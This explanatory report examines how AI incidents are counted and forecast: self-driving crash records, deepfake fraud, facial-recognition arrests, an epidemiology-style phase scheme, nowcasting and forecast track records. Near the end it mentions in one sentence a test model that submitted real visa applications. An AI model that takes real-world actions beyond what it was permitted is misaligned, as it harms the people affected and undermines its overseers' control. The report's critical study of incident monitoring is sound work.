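NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, and it warns that it has not adjusted the crash counts for mileage. It describes the crash reports as an early warning of possible defects, not a way to compare crash rates. IIHS, a road-safety institute that US insurers support, has asked the agency to require standardised mileage reports. These would help more than any refinement of the simulation, because the mileage estimates are now the least certain part of this calculation.

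### Cyberattacks and deepfake scams

Harms that people cause deliberately are much harder to classify, because criminals don't report how often they attempt them. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial organisations suffered data breaches after attacks that used AI. The AI Incident Database listed one matching case for the first year and two for the second.

They also used Verizon's yearly survey of breaches, in which recorded breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in who supplied data to Verizon, and the size of the victim is unknown for most breaches in the sector. No source separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Exposure is even less certain, because it should include every attempted attack, even failed and undetected ones. The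 result was "unclassifiable" on both counts.

The evidence of harm is better for deepfake investment scams, which use fake videos, images or voices to sell worthless investments. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. But the FBI first counted complaints that mention AI in its report for 2025, which has about 4,400 of them for investment fraud. Nobody knows how much that number grew, or how many victims never realised that a video was fake.

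For deepfake scams, exposure depends on what the analyst counts as an opportunity for harm. If it means receiving a scam, nobody has a usable count. Security companies report steep rises in deepfakes, but their figures cover different places and types of fraud. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts are probably growing faster than the number of victims, which would mean people are getting better at spotting the scams, but they don't trust the figures enough to classify the trend.

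If the opportunity means being reachable by scammers, the calculation is easy. About 249 million American adults use the internet, and that number has barely changed since 2023. A version of the case study that used this measure classified fraud as "escalating", because fraud rose while the number of people stayed flat. Both definitions are reasonable, but for different purposes. A police force deciding how many investigators to hire needs the number of victims per adult, while a bank checking whether its warnings to customers work needs the number of victims per scam attempt.

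Analysts also can't tell whether wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches reflect more dangerous systems or wider use. Only a few cases a year are published. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over several years, but state and local police, who use the technology most, don't publish comparable totals. The latest survey of how many police forces use it dates from 2020. If every force published its yearly number of searches, analysts would have a denominator for the rate of wrongful arrests, but they would still have to find the people who were wrongly arrested and released without publicity.

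## Phases and forecasts of incidents

Nobody has good exposure figures for harms such as deepfake scams and wrongful arrests, but officials still have to decide which to act on first. Public-health agencies face a similar problem early in an epidemic, when tests are scarce and reports arrive late. They often describe an outbreak by its phase, such as emergence, acceleration or decline, because they can judge the phase before they know how many people are ill. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to assign phases to kinds of AI incident in the same way.

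They give an example of how much people want such verdicts. Early in 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### The six phases

A type of incident can move down the table below as it spreads and people bring it under control, and back up if a safeguard stops working. The last column gives the rule Abraham and colleagues used to assign a phase to each month of their data on self-driving cars. "Average" means the average month in the same data, and "near" means within 0.3 standard deviations of that average (a standard deviation measures how much months typically differ from the average).

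| Phase | Meaning | Rule for one month |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident | No incidents |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic, without sustained growth | Below average, rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | Rising |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents persist at a high rate | Above average, not rising |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower rate and do less harm | Near average, not rising |
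| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild | Below average, not rising |

Abraham and colleagues suggest that officials only monitor a harm during its first two phases and send investigators when it is expanding rapidly or is endemic and unmitigated.

The rules do not match the meanings of the phases well. A month counts as "mitigated" if the number of incidents is low or middling and not rising, even if nobody has introduced a safeguard. The rules also compare each month's count only with the average for the same harm, so a harm that typically has 1,000 incidents a month and one that typically has two could both be "endemic, mitigated".

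### Correcting for late reports

The latest months always look quieter than they were, because journalists have not yet reported some of the incidents. Epidemiologists correct for this with a method called nowcasting. They work out from past cases what share usually becomes known within one month, two months and so on, and divide the latest count by that share:

estimated incidents = reports so far / share usually reported by now

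If journalists usually report 60% of incidents within a month, 30 reported incidents from last month imply about 50 in total (30 / 0.6). The delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to self-driving incidents implies a similar share, about 59% within 30 days. The estimate depends heavily on this share. If it were 50%, the same 30 reported incidents would imply a total of 60, and if it were 75%, a total of 40.

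The correction is least reliable for the newest months, when the smallest share of incidents has been reported. Abraham and colleagues multiply recent deepfake counts by up to five, so one extra report can add five incidents to the estimate. A month with no reports stays at zero whatever the multiplier, which matters for self-driving cars, where 57% of months had none.

Abraham and colleagues measure the time from an incident to the news report, which leaves out the further delay before somebody adds the incident to the database and it is counted. In its review of spring 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) lists newly added Croatian records of apparent deepfakes from 2023 and from August to October 2024. If newspapers covered those videos at the time, the calculation would show a delay of a few days, although the incidents were not counted until more than a year after they happened.

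### Self-driving cars and California's records

Self-driving cars are a rare case where phases inferred from news reports can be checked. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025, and compared those since January 2019 with the state's collision reports.

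The two sets of records were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the database by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance, so kappa was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

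That figure makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. In 46 of the 85 months compared, the database had no incident and the rules assigned "no evidenced occurrence". California had a collision every month, so its records could never get that label, and those 46 months could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. (The paper counts 85 months, but the dates it gives span only 74.)

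The two sources also cover different events, which explains some of their disagreement. The database's 75 incidents come from several states and include Teslas with a human driver in charge. One of the three rated most severe involves the navigation app Waze and a wildfire.

The database still missed changes that a regulator would care about. After Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the level of incidents in the database rose, because the accident that led to the suspension drew so much coverage.

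Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by the miles that self-driving cars covered in California. From December 2020 to November 2024 there were 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. They describe this rate as declining and attribute the number of incidents to more driving rather than greater danger. But a flat rate would produce a slope at least this large about 27% of the time (p = 0.274), so the decline was not statistically significant. The slope would roughly halve the rate over the four years, but the data can't distinguish that from no change.

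The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles from only one, so it would rise if companies expanded faster outside California, even if their cars were no more dangerous. Dividing California's collisions by California's miles would avoid this. With 793 collision reports in the state's records, it would also give a much less noisy result.

### Deepfakes and the tools blamed for them

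Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's records, so Abraham and colleagues used a proxy for exposure. They counted the stars, a kind of bookmark, that users had given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months to account for tools going out of date.

They then built a statistical model of 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. It predicts the monthly number of incidents from the stars, the number of Google searches for "deepfake" and a growth curve. They measured excess risk as how far the actual number exceeded the prediction. An algorithm then searched for dates when the average excess shifted and found the main break in March 2022. On their simplified scale, deepfakes were dormant for the 60 months before the break and endemic for the 43 months after it.

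The paper attributes the break in early 2022 to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out too late to have caused it. Ecosyste.ms' *Roop*, a page in an index of open-source software, dates the creation of Roop's project to 28 May 2023, 14 months after the break. Ecosyste.ms' *FaceFusion* dates the start of that project to 17 August 2023, 17 months after the break. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025), a review of the technology, gives slightly later dates for both. The tools may have contributed to the surge in the raw number of incidents during 2023.

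The date of the break is also uncertain. When Abraham and colleagues let stars lose their value faster, the date moved to February 2022. A rerun with the original 24-month figure gave September 2021, and in a more sensitive version of the search, excess risk did not rise clearly above its average until January 2023. The increase in deepfake incidents is much clearer, from fewer than one a month in the database before the break to 6.5 a month after it.

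The paper calls the change "irreversible", which is too strong. In the more sensitive version, excess risk returned almost to its average between February and September 2025. Incidents reached 13.2 a month, the highest level in the data, but stars had also grown quickly, so incidents were no longer unusually high for the popularity of the tools. That could mean that deepfakes had become less dangerous per use, or only that stars are a poor measure of use, since someone who makes a deepfake with a commercial app adds no star.

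Abraham and colleagues also credit an August 2020 TikTok policy with a significant fall in risk, based on a comparison of the three months before it with the three months after. The database was recording about one deepfake incident every three to five months at the time, so a single case more or less could have produced the result.

### Whether experts should declare the phase

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should choose the phase, informed by a statistical model. One reason is the failed match with California's records. Another is that a phase depends on facts that incident counts don't contain, such as whether anyone has introduced an effective safeguard. In the deepfake study, the six-phase rules gave "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers changed this to "endemic, unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had lastingly reduced deepfake risk.

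Experts can also judge whether anyone can respond to a harm. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within days after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. No single company can withdraw deepfake tools, because programmers had copied them thousands of times before any regulator took an interest. Two harms in the same phase may therefore need very different responses.

To show that people can do better than the model, Abraham and colleagues read the self-driving records themselves, without using California's data. They excluded Teslas and chose three events as turning points: the first recorded Waymo incident, in February 2016; a Cruise crash in June 2022, which marked the company's expansion; and the October 2023 accident that led Cruise to stop. According to the paper, these events identify two of the most important shifts in California's collision record. The nearest shifts were in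 December 2021, six months before the June 2022 crash, and August 2023, two months before the October 2023 accident.

This is weak evidence for expert judgement. The readers were the researchers themselves, not an independent panel, and the paper does not show that they chose the events before seeing California's data. Cruise's withdrawal was also well known. The researchers assumed that companies don't make their cars more dangerous, but a regulator would want to know whether that is true. They also identified changes in how many cars were on the road, but did not assign any of the six phases.

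A fairer test would give the same records to several experts who had not seen the collision data, ask each to choose a phase for each six-month period, and measure how well they agreed with each other and with California's records. Strong agreement is far from certain, since the two reviewers in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot reached a kappa of only 0.31 on how severe incidents were. The paper is good evidence that a model working from news reports should not declare phases alone, but it doesn't establish that experts would do it well.

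### What forecasting adds

Trend descriptions, such as those in the OECD's working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, cover the past. A forecast gives the number of incidents expected in a specific future period, and how uncertain that number is, so that anyone can check it later. Sidhu and colleagues note that forecasting is established in epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping, while work on AI incidents has mostly looked for patterns and causes.

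Time-series models predict future numbers from past ones. Abraham and colleagues used such a model for self-driving incidents. Each month's forecast is 95.4% of the previous forecast plus 4.6% of the number of incidents that actually occurred. If the model had forecast 0.6 incidents and four occurred, the next forecast would be 0.954 × 0.6 + 0.046 × 4, or about 0.76. One bad month therefore hardly changes the forecast, which is sensible if bad months are mostly chance but dangerous if they are the start of a new trend. The method needs a long series of consistently collected records.

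When accidents are too rare to form a series, an analyst can instead estimate their rate from near misses, as in the hospital's fault tree. Multiplying the omission rate by the share of omissions that nurses miss and by the chance that a missed omission injures a patient gives 1.5 injuries per million notes. A year with 100,000 notes would have 0.15 expected injuries and about a 14% chance of at least one.

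This calculation needs a nearly complete count of near misses and the probability that each safeguard fails. If nurses logged only half the omissions, the forecast would be half what it should be, and nothing in the log would reveal the error. Voluntary reports are a poor basis for such a count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that even NASA's confidential aviation reporting scheme comes with a warning that its reports can't be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

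Where neither kind of data exists, forecasters rely on judgement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 135 forecasters put the chance that an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage before 2032 at 75% (*Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*). No series of past disasters could produce that estimate, so its usefulness depends on how good the forecasters are.

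### How published forecasts have fared

Abraham and colleagues forecast about 0.8 self-driving incidents a month in the AI Incident Database from March 2025 to February 2026. Their range ran from −0.9 to 2.5, which includes impossible negative counts and suggests that the method does not suit such small numbers. The forecast, about ten incidents a year, also covers only a tiny part of what happens on the road. Mengesha and colleagues' figures imply that companies reported roughly 1,000 crashes to the federal regulator in 2025.

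For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues ran three models on the same data to forecast the year after September 2025.

| Model's assumption | Incidents a month | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The peak has passed, and numbers fall back | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |
| Numbers settle at a new, higher level | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Recent growth continues | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |

The top and bottom ranges don't overlap, so at least one model's uncertainty estimate was badly wrong. The average of the three, 9.3, doesn't show that disagreement.

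Atherton's reviews and the spring one allow a rough check of the three forecasts. The database added 365 incidents of all kinds from November 2025 to July 2026, or about 41 a month. Deepfakes made up about a quarter of the database when Abraham and colleagues collected their data, and at that share they would account for about ten of the incidents added each month. If their share is now half, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's figure for AI-generated media suggests, the number is about 20. The lowest forecast was therefore almost certainly too low. It is harder to tell which of the other two is closer, because some of the added incidents happened years earlier.

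A much simpler method, assuming that the previous year's growth rate will continue, would have forecast the 2025 total closely. Incidents in Stanford's AI Index grew by 56.4% in 2024, according to RockCyber, a security consultancy. The same growth in 2025 would have given 364 incidents, and the AI Index counted 362. The method gives about 560 for 2026. That forecast may also be close, since the database's numbering rose by 467 between the end of January and mid-November. But one accurate year could be luck, and the method predicts how many records editors will create, which may have little to do with how much harm AI does.

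Crowds can also forecast this kind of count. In Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), the drug company Roche asked how many health-care cases the OECD's monitor would list from February to May 2026. The total for those months had risen from 59 in 2024 to 103 in 2025, and the same percentage rise would have brought it to about 180. The forecasters expected growth to slow sharply. At one point, they gave a 72.5% chance to a total between 105 and 134 and only 2% to 165 or more. The OECD uses software to identify cases, so a change in that software could move the total toward either the forecast or the earlier trend, even if nothing changed in hospitals.

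### Why AI incidents are hard to forecast

The problem of sparse records is greatest for the worst harms. If a kind of disaster has not happened in ten years, we can be 95% confident only that it happens less than 0.3 times a year on average. A rate just below that limit would still give a 78% chance of at least one disaster in the next five years. A decade without a disaster is therefore compatible with a chance as high as Metaculus's 75%, and with one close to zero.

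New kinds of failure can't be forecast by extrapolating from past incidents, because none have been recorded. A forecaster who looked at past incidents in 2024 would have found no case of a test model submitting real visa applications, and so would have predicted none. Sidhu and colleagues list forecasting novel failures as an open problem. Near misses are probably the best early sign of such failures, so the control near misses that companies report under the October 2026 federal practices could help if enough companies take part.

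Changes in reporting rules can also make a forecast wrong. When the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, companies will have to report some incidents that they might otherwise have kept private. Officials may then receive more incident reports even if the systems are no more dangerous. Forecasters should therefore count incidents that companies report under these laws separately from those that journalists find.

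Finally, AI systems change faster than incident records accumulate, so past rates describe models that companies may already have replaced. One remedy is to make forecasts conditional on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, asked forecasters many of its questions under specific scenarios of AI progress, which helps distinguish the risk due to rapid progress from other risk.

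The hospital could do something similar on a small scale. A forecast based on the omission rate before the update would have been valid only for the old model. If the software firm ran each new version on several thousand old charts of patients on blood thinners before switching, the hospital could base its next forecast on the omission rate of the model that will write the notes.
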